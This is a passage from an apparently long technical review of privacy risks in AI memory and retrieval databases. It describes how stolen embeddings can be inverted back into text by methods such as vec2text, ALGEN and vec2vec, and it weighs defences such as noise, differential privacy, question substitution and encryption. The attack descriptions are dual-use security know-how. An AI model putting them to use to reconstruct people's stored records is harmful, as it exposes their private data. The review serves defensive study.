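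Central and local storage can expose the same number of people on average, but central storage concentrates the losses in rare, large break-ins. Suppose that a million people use an assistant with memory. Using invented figures, suppose also that its central server has a 1% chance each year of a break-in that exposes everyone, and that each person's computer has a 1% chance of an infection that exposes its owner. Both designs then expose an average of 10,000 people's memories a year (0.01 × 1,000,000). With local storage, about 10,000 people are exposed every year. Most years pass without loss under central storage, but a single break-in exposes all one million.

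The real chances of a breach surely differ. A central store is a more valuable target, so skilled attackers will spend more effort on it than on any one laptop. But it also has staff to defend it, and one repair protects everyone. McKinsey and Codeway both closed their gaps within hours of hearing about them. An OpenClaw user may never notice an infection, and one who does has to remove it and replace every stolen key alone.

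Central storage does not protect users whose own computers are infected, either. An infostealer that finds a saved ChatGPT login can give a thief access to the account and its memories. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* ("ChatGPT has become a corporate leak"), reports that stolen AI account details from 80,000 organisations have turned up in infostealers' logs. Changing the password may not end a session that an intruder already has open. In the invented example, someone with central storage loses their memories if either the server or their own computer is compromised, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%. Local storage roughly halves this person's risk if their computer is no more likely to be infected than anyone else's.

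That advantage shrinks if the agent relies on a model that runs on someone else's servers. The agent then has to send the relevant parts of the memory files with each request, and the company running the servers may keep them. Ordinary prompts like these carried the credentials that Dragos planted out of its researchers' control.

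## Recovering text from stolen embeddings

Most of the databases described so far held text that anyone who got in could read. Some operators keep only the embeddings in the database and store the text elsewhere. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement with an outside database service. A company computes the embeddings itself and sends only those to the service. The service answers each search with the number of the closest entry, and the company's own software looks up the text for that number. A thief who broke into the service would find only long lists of numbers.

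### Why embeddings seemed safe

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption among people who build systems that use embeddings, which is that encoders lose the exact words of a text. This seemed likely because people cannot read embeddings, encoders do not run backwards, and encoders are meant to represent meaning. Elaasar and Lopes add that an organisation may keep only embeddings to comply with a data-minimisation policy, which requires it to hold no more data than it needs. If someone can turn the embeddings back into text, that organisation still holds the data it meant to give up.

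The first doubts came in 2020, when Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan recovered more than half of the words in a text from its embedding, but not their order, according to *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025). Even unordered words can be revealing. The list "July, user, Singapore, flies" conveys most of what the traveller's memory entry says. In 2023 another group trained a language model to write whole sentences from embeddings, and the results were fluent and close in meaning to the originals.

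Morris and colleagues tested both methods on passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly 24 words of English. About half the tokens in the reconstructions were right, but neither method recovered any passage exactly. Morris and colleagues' own method, vec2text, recovered 92% of the same passages word for word.

This is less surprising given how much an embedding can hold. GTR-base, the encoder in that test, produces 768 numbers for each text, or 24,576 bits at the usual 32 bits per number. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes just under 15 bits, so a 32-token passage needs fewer than 500 bits. The embedding has room for about fifty times that, so nothing forced the encoder to discard the words, even though it wasn't designed to keep them.

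By the same arithmetic, long texts should be harder to recover. An embedding from GTR-base has 768 numbers whether the text is a sentence or several pages. A 2,000-token document would need about 30,000 bits by this count, which is more than the embedding holds. Real language is predictable and needs fewer bits, so the calculation doesn't give an exact limit.

### Searching for the text that fits

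Inverting an embedding amounts to a search. Let e be the stolen embedding and φ the encoder, so that φ(x) is the embedding of a text x. The attacker wants the text whose embedding points in the direction closest to e:

x̂ = arg max over x of cos(φ(x), e)

Here "arg max over x" means the text x that gives the highest value, and x̂ is the attacker's reconstruction. The invented two-number embeddings from the first section show how the scoring works. Suppose that a thief has stolen (4, 3), which belongs to "The user flies to Singapore in July." The thief can run the encoder on any sentence and compare:

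| The thief's guess | Its embedding | Similarity to the stolen embedding |
|---|---|---|
| "The user likes vegetarian recipes." | (4, −3) | 0.28 |
| "When is my work trip?" | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| "The user flies to Singapore in July." | (4, 3) | 1 |

Different sentences rarely share a direction when embeddings have hundreds of numbers. With only two numbers, many would, and a score of 1 would be weak evidence of a match. Morris and colleagues assume that an attacker who reaches exactly 1 has found the original, and they saw no sign in their experiments that shared directions caused problems.

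Vec2text recovers a text from its embedding by making an informed guess and improving it. Trying every text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10^143 texts of 32 tokens. One model, trained on many texts and their embeddings, writes a first attempt. The software runs the encoder on that attempt, and a second model uses the difference between the resulting embedding and the stolen one to write a corrected version. The software then repeats the encoding and correction.

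Morris and colleagues use an example sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass from a Wikipedia article. In a table, they break each version of the sentence into its facts.

| Version | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | |
| First guess | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
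| Second guess | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Third guess | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Fourth guess | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The second guess scores 0.99 despite having the wrong day and town, so a high score does not guarantee that the details are right. The third guess differs from the original only by a comma. It would be just as useful to a thief, but it would not count towards the exact-match rate, the share of texts that a method recovers exactly.

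Exact recovery depends mostly on checking each guess by re-embedding it. Morris and colleagues trained one version that could re-embed its guesses and another that could edit them but never saw the resulting embeddings. After 50 rounds, the re-embedding version had recovered 52.0% of passages exactly, compared with 4.2% for the other. The quality of the opening guess hardly mattered. After 20 rounds, the re-embedding version recovered 50.0% when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from a guess by the model that normally supplies one.

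### When the thief can use the same encoder

To use Vec2text, a thief must know which encoder made the embeddings, be able to run it on chosen texts, and collect a large set of texts with their embeddings to train on. These requirements are modest for a popular commercial encoder, because anyone can pay to use it. Morris and colleagues calculate that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each cost $35 at 2023 prices.

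The 92% recovery rate comes from the most favourable setting tested, in which the training and test texts were both Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. It also required the software to follow several guesses at once. When the software followed only one guess at a time, the rate was 41%.

Longer passages were much harder to recover exactly. In the fairest comparison, which uses web passages and a single encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of passages exactly when the passages averaged about 32 tokens, and 8.0% when they averaged about 81. Some of that drop is expected because a longer text offers more chances for a mistake. If every token had the same independent chance of being right, 60.9% at 32 tokens would imply about 98.5% accuracy per token, and about 28% of the 81-token passages would be recovered exactly. The actual figure is much lower,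 so the method was also less accurate per token on longer passages.

The longer reconstructions still revealed much of the original text, scoring 84 out of 100 on an overlap measure that ignores word order. On 15 other collections of text, the score fell as the texts grew longer, from 98.6 for Quora questions of about 16 tokens to 51.5 for news articles cut at 128 tokens. Many of the matching tokens in a news article may be common words such as "the" and "of", so a score of 51.5 may overstate how much information was recovered.

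Morris and colleagues also tried hospital notes, cut to 32 tokens and chosen so that each contained at least one name. The names were fake, because the hospital data had been stripped of real ones and other researchers had inserted substitutes. Vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. One note about an intubated baby began with the name "Rhona Arntson", which came back as "Rhona Arpson". The rest was scrambled in places but kept the essential fact:

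| Original | Reconstruction |
|---|---|
| "infant remains orally intubated on imv" | "infant remains intubated orally on resp. imv." |

The exact-match rate can greatly understate what leaks. To someone stealing medical records, the name and the breathing tube are the valuable parts. General medical words such as "arrived" and "transferred" were recovered most reliably, and precise descriptions, such as the time a patient came off a ventilator, were recovered least reliably.

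*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiments. The replication recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages, compared with 92.0% in the original, and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages, compared with 8.0%. It used the models Morris and colleagues had released, so the close match confirms the reported results but doesn't show that others could train equally good models from scratch.

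Seputis and colleagues could not repeat the 60.9% result because Morris and colleagues had never released the model behind it. When they ran the available model, built for texts of up to 128 tokens, on the 32-token passages, it recovered only 4.8%. Each of the two released models did best near the length it was trained on. A thief whose model was trained on a different length could therefore do far worse than the published figures, although a patient thief could train several models.

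Results on other kinds of text were mixed. The overlap score for Quora questions was almost the same as in the original paper, but the score for a set of scientific abstracts was 43.8, compared with the 56.6 that Morris and colleagues reported. Seputis and colleagues suspect the gap comes from differences in the models and in sample sizes, which ranged from 90 to 200 texts in the original.

Seputis and colleagues also tested passwords from a 2015 leak at the web host 000Webhost. From embeddings made by the OpenAI encoder, vec2text recovered 36% of easy passwords such as "sandy13", 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. It recovered none from GTR-base embeddings, and they could not say why. They embedded each password on its own, so the experiment doesn't cover passwords inside support tickets, like those that Orca found, where a password shares its embedding with the rest of the ticket.

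### Newer commercial encoders

The encoders in those studies date from 2021 and 2022. Elaasar and Lopes tested two newer commercial ones, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained new vec2text models for each encoder and tested them on 800 texts in each of five categories. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, or about a dozen words. A reconstruction counted as exact if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

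| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The general instructions, reworded | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Snippets of program code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The "instructions" are requests that people might type into a chatbot. The health-related ones are ordinary questions containing words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", and none come from medical records. Many follow a set pattern, like "What are the symptoms of...", which probably makes them easier to guess. The lower rates for reworded instructions fit that explanation, though Elaasar and Lopes did not run an experiment that could confirm it.

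Elaasar and Lopes warn against concluding from the table that OpenAI's encoder is the least private of the three, because they tried only one attack and trained each model once. The results for GTR-base show how much the attack matters. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from its embeddings, while Elaasar and Lopes recovered 9%. Morris and colleagues had trained their model on Wikipedia passages of the same length as the test texts, and they used far more computing on each search. Elaasar and Lopes had trained theirs on web passages that were mostly longer than the test texts. With more effort, the rates in the table would probably rise.

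The results may also overstate how much the embeddings reveal, because Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how many of these texts a language model could produce without any embedding, or with the wrong one. The chance of guessing every word of a 12-word question blind must be tiny, so guessing can't account for much of the exact-match rate. It could have more effect on their looser score, which measures how close each reconstruction is in meaning to the original. That score was above 87 out of 100 for all the ordinary prose, but it doesn't show whether a name, a date or an amount was correct.

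### Getting by with less preparation

Later methods try to avoid collecting millions of examples and training a new model for every encoder. ALGEN, by Chen and colleagues, trains one text-writing model on public text for an encoder that the attacker controls. To attack a different encoder, it needs some texts and the embeddings that the target system made from them. It uses these pairs to calculate how to convert the target's embeddings into a form that the text-writing model can use.

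Chen and colleagues report their results as Rouge-L, a score out of 100 based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the original and the reconstruction, allowing gaps. If the original is "The user flies to Singapore in July" and the reconstruction is "The user went to Singapore in June", five of the seven words match, so the score is 5/7, or about 71, even though the month is wrong.

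With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 on embeddings from two OpenAI encoders. On the encoders where Chen and colleagues compared the two methods, vec2text scored below 20 when limited to the same amount of data. ALGEN passed 20 with 30 pairs and reached about 10 with one pair.

Chen and colleagues present the single-pair result as a partial success, which is generous given that random numbers in place of real embeddings scored 7. The 1,000-pair result is much more convincing, and some of the reconstructed sentences were nearly perfect. ALGEN's text-writing model scored only 54 even on embeddings from its own encoder, which need no conversion, so a better writing model might raise all of these scores.

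A thief could get such pairs from a partial leak of the original documents or by already knowing some of the indexed texts. A company's index usually contains some published material, such as press releases and product manuals, so the thief may not need leaked documents. The thief would still have to work out which embedding belongs to which document.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares what published inversion methods require, including two more that need no training for a particular encoder. ZSInvert, from 2025, uses an ordinary language model to propose texts and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. Zero2Text, from 2026, also needs no leaked pairs, and adjusts its conversion between encoders as it runs. With either method, the attacker must be able to run the target encoder on the guessed texts.

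Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, argue that earlier methods were unrealistic because they needed either too many queries to the encoder or training data too similar to the stolen texts. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, objects to querying the encoder repeatedly at all and reconstructs text from the embedding alone. If that works as well as checking each guess against the encoder, a company that sells access to one could no longer rely on streams of similar requests to spot an attack in progress.

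### When the thief doesn't know the encoder

All of this assumes that the thief at least knows which encoder produced the embeddings. A stolen database may contain only numbers, with no record of the encoder. The encoder might also be private, so that outsiders can't run it.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) describes vec2vec, software that learns to translate embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a familiar one. Two encoders give the same sentence completely different numbers, but sentences that are close together under one encoder tend to be close together under the other. A large collection of embeddings therefore has much the same overall shape whichever encoder made it, and vec2vec learns the translation by matching the two shapes. It does this without running the unknown encoder or using any text's embeddings from both encoders,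 but the attacker must know that the data is text and which language it is in.

To test a translation, the researchers mixed the correct embedding with thousands of others and checked whether the translated embedding was closest to the correct one. This happened 82% to 100% of the time on Wikipedia-based text like the training data, 53% to 100% on tweets, and 1% to 100% on hospital records, depending on the pair of encoders. The near-perfect results on hospital records came from two encoders built on the same base model, whose embeddings were already similar without translation.

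The researchers then tested what the translated embeddings revealed about patients. For each record, they picked the ten closest names from a list of 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if at least one was right. When the two encoders had different base models, the success rate was 9% to 36%, compared with 3% to 20% for embeddings that weren't translated. Vec2vec usually helped, but a thief would still be wrong about most patients.

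The same experiment suggests a greater risk for operators who use a well-known encoder. When the researchers used the correct encoder to compare the records with the disease list, at least one of the ten closest disease names was right for 76% to 100% of records. They did not need to reconstruct any text or train an inversion model. A patient may have several of the listed conditions, which makes one hit in ten easier. But an attacker with a stolen index can still narrow down which people have a certain illness by embedding the names of illnesses and looking for close matches.

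Jha and colleagues also tried to reconstruct text from translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the best pairs of encoders, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed some information about 40 of them (80%). Revealing some information is a low bar. One email was about an expense report awaiting approval, and its reconstruction mentioned an "upcoming expense statement". In another, a complaint about Enron's television coverage became a complaint by an employee to the public. Someone reading these reconstructions would learn roughly what each email was about, but could be misled about the rest.

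Vec2vec needs a large number of embeddings. With embeddings from one million texts, its translations between two of the encoders found the right match 92% of the time. That fell to 81% with 50,000 texts and 1% with 10,000. A single person's memory store, with its handful of entries, would be too small for this method, but an index the size of Lilli's would be easily large enough.

A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), speeds up the translation step by replacing vec2vec's neural networks with a simpler calculation. It takes under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Using about 26,000 embeddings from each encoder, Dar found the right match at least 96% of the time. Dar tested only one dataset, with both encoders applied to the same kind of text, and did not try to recover text or personal facts. It is unknown whether the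 simpler method would work on hospital records, where vec2vec performed poorly.

Hiding the encoder's name may not work for long. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an outsider can sometimes identify the encoder by asking a search system questions and seeing which documents come back, because different encoders rank documents differently. They tested 13 encoders. When the system returned three documents per question, 1,249 of the 7,433 questions they generated were each enough to single out the right encoder. The attack reveals no stored text, and it requires a list of candidates that includes the right encoder and a copy of the documents being searched. An attacker could have that copy for a search engine over public web pages, but not for most private company indexes. But companies mostly choose from a short list of popular encoders, so a thief could often guess which one was used.

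### Comparing the results

The main figures come from very different tests, and the scores in the last column don't measure the same thing.

| Study | What the attacker needs | Length of text | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base, free to query; millions of training examples | 32 tokens | Wikipedia passages | 92.0% exact |
| Morris and colleagues | The same | 32 tokens | Hospital notes with inserted names | 26.0% exact; 89.2% of full names |
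| Morris and colleagues | An OpenAI encoder, free to query; millions of training examples | About 32 tokens | Web passages | 60.9% exact |
| Morris and colleagues | The same | About 81 tokens | Web passages | 8.0% exact |
| Seputis and colleagues | The released vec2text models and their encoders | 32 and about 81 tokens | Wikipedia and web passages | 94.0% and 8.1% exact |
| Elaasar and Lopes | A newer OpenAI encoder, free to query; millions of training examples | 60 to 80 characters | Health-related and general instructions | 47.4% and 24.5% exact |
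| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 texts with their embeddings from the target encoder | Sentences | English text | Rouge-L of about 41 |
| Jha and colleagues | A large set of embeddings from an unknown encoder | At most 512 tokens | 50 Enron emails | Some information from up to 80% |
| Jha and colleagues | The same | At most 512 tokens | Hospital records | One right disease in ten guesses for 9% to 36%, across different base models |

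Text length affects how much an attacker could recover from each kind of store. A chunk in a company's index is often a few hundred words long. Vec2text's longest test texts were 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, and at that length it recovered about half of the tokens correctly. From a stolen index of ordinary chunks, the published methods would probably recover subjects, some names and scattered phrases, but would be unlikely to recover a readable contract.

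By contrast, a saved memory such as "The user flies to Singapore in July" is about as short as the texts that Elaasar and Lopes tested. In every study that varied text length with a suitably trained model, recovery worked best on short texts. So the personal memory store, which holds the smallest amount of text, may also be the easiest to reconstruct from embeddings alone. Documents that a company cuts into very small chunks to make search more precise may be similarly easy to reconstruct.

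Names and figures should be assessed separately, because a thief often wants one detail rather than the exact wording. Only the hospital-note test counted names, and those notes were very short. Elaasar and Lopes did not count names, numbers or other sensitive details. Bank account numbers and purchase prices are hard to recover by inversion, because the surrounding sentence gives few clues to the digits and a version with one wrong digit may have almost the same embedding. For example, the wrong birth date in the Nabo Gass example scored 0.99.

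A thief who can run the encoder can check a reconstruction by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen embedding. If the similarity score is exactly 1, the text is almost certainly right, and if it is 0.99, some detail is probably wrong. The thief can then try other dates or amounts in the same sentence and see which fits best. This check doesn't work when the encoder is unknown, because the translated embedding is only approximately right. Even the correct text would not score 1, so the thief can't tell a plausible but false name from the true one.

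All of these researchers worked on embeddings they had made themselves from texts they already had. They knew how the texts had been split into chunks, and in most cases they had suitable training data. A stolen database may contain chunks of many lengths, in several languages, with a file name or date added before embedding. The embedding values may also be rounded or otherwise altered, and some operators add noise or encrypt them. Any of these differences could lower the recovery rates.

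Attacks could recover more than published results show. Elaasar and Lopes say their results set no upper limit on what an attack could achieve, and Jha and colleagues call theirs a lower bound. A thief can also keep a stolen database until methods improve, since its data may stay sensitive for decades. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers cut the number of example pairs an attacker needs from millions to a thousand or none, and the time to translate between encoders from days to minutes. Morris and colleagues concluded that operators should protect embeddings as carefully as the text they came from, and Elaasar and Lopes recommend the same access controls and deletion rules for both.

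## Protecting stored text and vectors with noise or encryption

Ordinary encryption works well for protecting text that nobody needs to search. It turns similar sentences into unrelated strings, so a database can no longer match "When is my work trip?" with "The user flies to Singapore in July." A searchable embedding has to stay close to the embeddings of similar texts, even after an operator alters it for protection. A thief can also use that closeness, for example to test a guess such as "The user has diabetes" against a protected embedding.

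Most proposed methods protect only the embeddings, so they achieve nothing if the same record stores the chunk's text in readable form.

### Random noise

The simplest method adds a small random number to each number in an embedding before saving it:

φ(x) + λε

Here φ(x) is the embedding of the text x, ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ sets the strength of the noise. The noise moves each embedding slightly in a random direction. Most of an embedding's nearest neighbours stay the same, but vec2text, which checks each guess against the stolen embedding, no longer has the exact embedding to compare with.

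The 2023 vec2text paper measured how adding noise to GTR-base embeddings of texts cut to 32 tokens affected search and text reconstruction. It scored search from 0 to 1 by how high the relevant documents ranked, and reconstruction by BLEU, a score out of 100 for matching sequences of words.

| Noise level λ | Search quality | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
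| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

A noise level of 0.01 seems to be a good tradeoff, since search lost about 2% of its quality while reconstruction fell to 13% of its former score. The next level up, 0.1, destroyed search because it moves each embedding too far. For an embedding of length 1 with 768 numbers, adding noise of 0.01 to every number shifts it by 0.01 × √768, or about 0.28. At 0.1 the shift is 2.8, nearly three times the embedding's length.

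The attack in that test was trained only on clean embeddings, and the vec2text team warned that one trained to expect noise might do better. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, built such an attack, which estimates the clean embedding before reconstructing the text. Their attacker can submit texts to the noisy encoder and knows the type and strength of the noise, but never sees a clean embedding of any target. The table gives their results for GTR-base at a noise level of 0.01. Word overlap ignores word order.

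| Attack | BLEU | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No noise on the target | 62.5 | 86.6 |
| Noisy target, attack trained on clean embeddings | 13.5 | 50.1 |
| Noisy target, attack trained on noisy embeddings | 19.2 | 58.1 |
| Noisy target, attack that removes noise first | 48.8 | 77.2 |

An attack that removed the noise before reconstructing the text reached 78% of the BLEU score obtained without noise. The earlier attack, which noise had apparently defeated, still recovered about half of the words, so the noise had damaged word order more than the words themselves. With another encoder, GTE-base, the new attack reached a BLEU score of 31.5, compared with 43.9 without noise.

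Stronger noise helps only a little, and it makes search worse. At a noise level of 0.02, the attack still scored 39.7, although Wang and colleagues had trained it for 0.01. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured a 15% loss of search quality at 0.02 on a collection of scientific abstracts, compared with 5% at 0.01.

Length protected some texts more than noise did. On news articles, which averaged 61 tokens, the attack scored only 10.2 without noise, and the denoising attack scored 7.9. Wang and colleagues did not count recovered names or numbers, so their scores don't show how often a thief would get a particular detail right. Many real thieves could also run the encoder without noise, which their attacker could not do, because operators may add noise to the output of a public encoder that anyone can run.

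### Noise aimed at sensitive details

Differential privacy gives a limit on what noise can leak, whatever attack a thief uses. In the version that suits embeddings, the limit depends on distance. Let M be the procedure that adds noise, x and x′ any two embeddings that it might receive, d(x, x′) the distance between them and O any set of possible outputs. The procedure must satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(b × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

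where b is the privacy budget (usually written ε), and a smaller b means more noise. Suppose that two embeddings of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.99, like the right and wrong birth dates in the Nabo Gass example. They lie about 0.14 apart. With a budget of 10, seeing the noisy embedding can multiply the odds of one text over the other by at most e^1.4, or about 4. Two unrelated texts with a similarity of 0 lie 1.41 apart, and for them the limit is about 1.4 million. The guarantee therefore hides a date among similar sentences far better than it hides the subject. It covers only the noisy embedding, so it offers nothing if the text is readable elsewhere, and it weakens each time the operator releases a fresh noisy copy of the same text.

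Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* that some numbers in an embedding reveal more than others about a given kind of secret, so spreading noise evenly wastes some of it. Their method, SPARSE, lets the data's owner choose what to protect, such as diseases or cities. It learns which numbers best distinguish sentences that contain those words from the same sentences without them, and adds more noise to those numbers.

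On a benchmark of similar sentences, targeted noise with a privacy budget of 10 cut the share of sensitive words recovered by vec2text from 60% to 19%, while the embeddings' usefulness score fell from 74 to 65. Evenly spread noise with the same budget cut recovery to 22% and the usefulness score to 61, so targeting brought a modest gain. The table shows results for SPARSE on a financial search task.

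| Privacy budget | Sensitive words recovered | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77% | 33.6 |
| 40 | 68% | 33.9 |
| 20 | 53% | 32.7 |
| 10 | 32% | 23.5 |
| 5 | 8% | 14.9 |

An operator who wants search to work almost as before would have to accept that more than half of the sensitive words can be recovered. Even the lower leakage figures may be optimistic, because vec2text is unusually sensitive to noise. On the sentence benchmark, an older attack that only guesses which words are present recovered 30% of the sensitive words at a budget of 10, compared with 19% for vec2text. Tsai and colleagues themselves warn of a false sense of security and note that secrets nobody thought to list may get less protection.

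Tang, Jiang and Niu (2025), in *TextCrafter*, train software to choose the noise for each embedding, rewarding it for keeping the result close to the original and for making a classifier less likely to detect personal information. Vec2text's BLEU score stayed below 3 on four collections of text. A program that sorted the protected texts into categories was right 75% to 79% of the time, compared with 63% to 73% with ordinary noise and 86% to 98.5% with no protection. Sorting texts into a few categories is much easier than finding one document among thousands, so these figures are weak evidence of how well search would work. Tang and colleagues also assume the attacker cannot obtain the trained software.

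Database vendors do not generally offer to add noise, but an operator can add it without their help. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, which reviewed vendors' practices in 2026, describes the usual protection as encryption of disks and network connections.

### Storing questions instead of documents

Shadow Queries, a method from Feng and colleagues, replaces the document embeddings in the database with embeddings of questions, stored in shuffled order. For each document, a language model writes ten questions that the document could answer, and a separate list links each question to its document. When the embedding of an employee's question is close to one of the stored embeddings, the software fetches the linked document. Despite its name, the method does not hide what the employee asks.

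Feng and colleagues ran vec2text on ten collections of documents cut to 32 tokens, and scored the single-word overlap between each reconstruction and its document out of 100. The average score was 91 without protection, 40 with noise at 0.01 and 27 with the questions. The score with the questions rose to 34 when the attacker knew the method and used the same language model to piece the document together. The comparison with noise is not quite fair, because they did not test the noisy embeddings against an attacker who expected noise. The denoising results suggest that the real gap between noise and the questions is wider.

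The change in search quality ranged across collections from a loss of 0.075 on arguments (from 0.412) to a gain of 0.038 on scientific claims (from 0.243). The operator also has to store ten embeddings for each document and run a language model over the whole collection once.

A thief can still learn a lot from a question. For a cancer paper, the model wrote a question about whether a named protein reduces tumours in multiple myeloma, which reveals the paper's subject. The method suits long documents, where each question covers one part. For a short memory, a question such as "When does the user fly to Singapore?" would reveal most of the secret.

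### Secret transformations

Another approach moves all the embeddings in the same secret way, so that they keep their positions relative to one another. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number does not work, as Feng and colleagues point out, because dividing each embedding by its own length undoes it. Rotation is harder to undo. Suppose that the operator gives the three invented embeddings a quarter turn:

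| Text | Original | After a quarter turn | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When is my work trip?" | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | |
| "The user flies to Singapore in July." | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | 0.96 |
| "The user likes vegetarian recipes." | (4, −3) | (3, 4) | 0 |

Applying the same secret rotation to every stored embedding preserves the similarities between them, so search works exactly as before if the operator also rotates each query. A thief who compares the rotated embeddings with those from the public encoder gets meaningless results. But in a two-dimensional example, anyone who learns that (4, 3) became (−3, 4) can work out the rotation and reverse it for the whole database.

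Real embeddings have far more numbers, but an attacker still needs only a small number of known pairs. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested three published methods and a combination of two of them. Some of these give each group of users its own secret transformation to keep one group's search from returning another group's documents, and no document crossed between groups in any test. At least 91% of the top ten results matched those of an unprotected search.

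With 200 to 400 pairs of original and protected embeddings, however, an attacker could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least eight of the top ten results. Encoders that produce longer embeddings offered no extra protection here. Nouyep and colleagues link this to the way embeddings cluster, with 90% of their variation along 159 to 291 directions. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, the attacker could also forge searches on behalf of a group they did not belong to. In the study, a user gets the pairs by colluding with the hosting company. As with ALGEN, an attacker could also get some pairs from published documents in a company's index.

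The hosting company can see which embeddings belong to the same group without having any pairs. Automatic sorting recovered the groups almost perfectly for all the methods. If a law firm had a group for each client, the host could count each client's documents without reading any.

One of the three methods is distance-comparison-preserving encryption. It combines a secret transformation with a little noise, so that a text clearly closer to the query than another stays closer after encryption. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) describes a stricter version that preserves comparisons between a query and the stored embeddings but scrambles comparisons between stored embeddings. A thief who copied the disk would learn less about which documents resemble each other. Anyone monitoring many searches on the server could still see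 which records come up most often.

Developers can already get this kind of encryption. Nouyep and colleagues ran it using a software kit from IronCore, though they know of no commercial product that uses the versions they tested.

### What the search results give away

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, examined what a server can infer when it can't read the records or the queries but can see which records each search returns. Records that are often returned together are probably about the same topic, so a server that knows the topics of a few records can infer the topics of others returned with them.

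The researchers simulated 2,000 searches that returned 100 records each, and gave the attacker the topics of 1% of the records. The attacker then labelled the rest:

| Records | Number of topics | Correct | Correct by always guessing the commonest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 84.3% | 45.1% |
| Questions posted on Yahoo | 10 | 64.9% | 31.8% |
| Medical exam questions | 21 | 47.0% | 9.6% |
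| Images | 100 | 27.8% | 5.3% |

The attacker still reached 66.9% on the news articles with no known records and only an estimate of how common each topic was, but did worse than simple guessing on the medical questions and images. The attack reveals the topics of records but not their wording, although a topic in a hospital's index could be a diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Quiver, a vector search system that supports distance-comparison-preserving encryption. At the strongest setting, the encryption added so much noise that searches found only 69% to 77% of the records they should have found. The attacker who knew 1% of the topics still scored 84.2% on the news articles, almost the same as before.

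Regularly changing the records' identifying numbers would weaken the attack, because the server could no longer recognise a record from one period to the next. When Zhang and colleagues simulated this, the attack's accuracy fell sharply, but they assumed that the change left no other trace and did not build a system that could do it.

### Searching without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. Cosine similarity between embeddings scaled to length 1 needs only multiplication and addition, so a server can in principle score every chunk without learning the question, the chunks or the scores.

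The main design choice is who holds the key that decrypts the result. In *PRAG* (2026), the client encrypts the embeddings under its own key before uploading them, and the server searches them in encrypted form. In *GoldenRetriever* (2026), the client encrypts the question, a retrieval server selects the relevant text without learning which text it selected, and the server that runs the language model holds the secret key. The company that hosts the index therefore learns neither the question nor which text was retrieved, but an intruder on the model's server could read what arrives there.

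The obstacle to searching encrypted embeddings is speed. Comparing one question with all 3.68 million chunks that CodeWall counted in McKinsey's Lilli would take about 2.8 billion multiplications if each embedding had 768 numbers. An ordinary processor does that quickly with unencrypted numbers, but each encrypted multiplication takes far more work. Ordinary databases also save time by skipping most records, but the choice of which records to skip reveals roughly what the question was about to the server. Zhang and colleagues note that schemes that hide this add computation, network traffic or setup difficulties. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 152 papers, still lists searchable encryption as a direction for future work.

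### Client-held keys and protected hardware

If only the user's device or the customer's servers hold the key, neither someone who steals the disk nor the hosting company can read the stored data. Unless the system uses encrypted search, the client must search the data itself or have no search at all. For example, Claude's business customers who manage their own keys can't search past chats.

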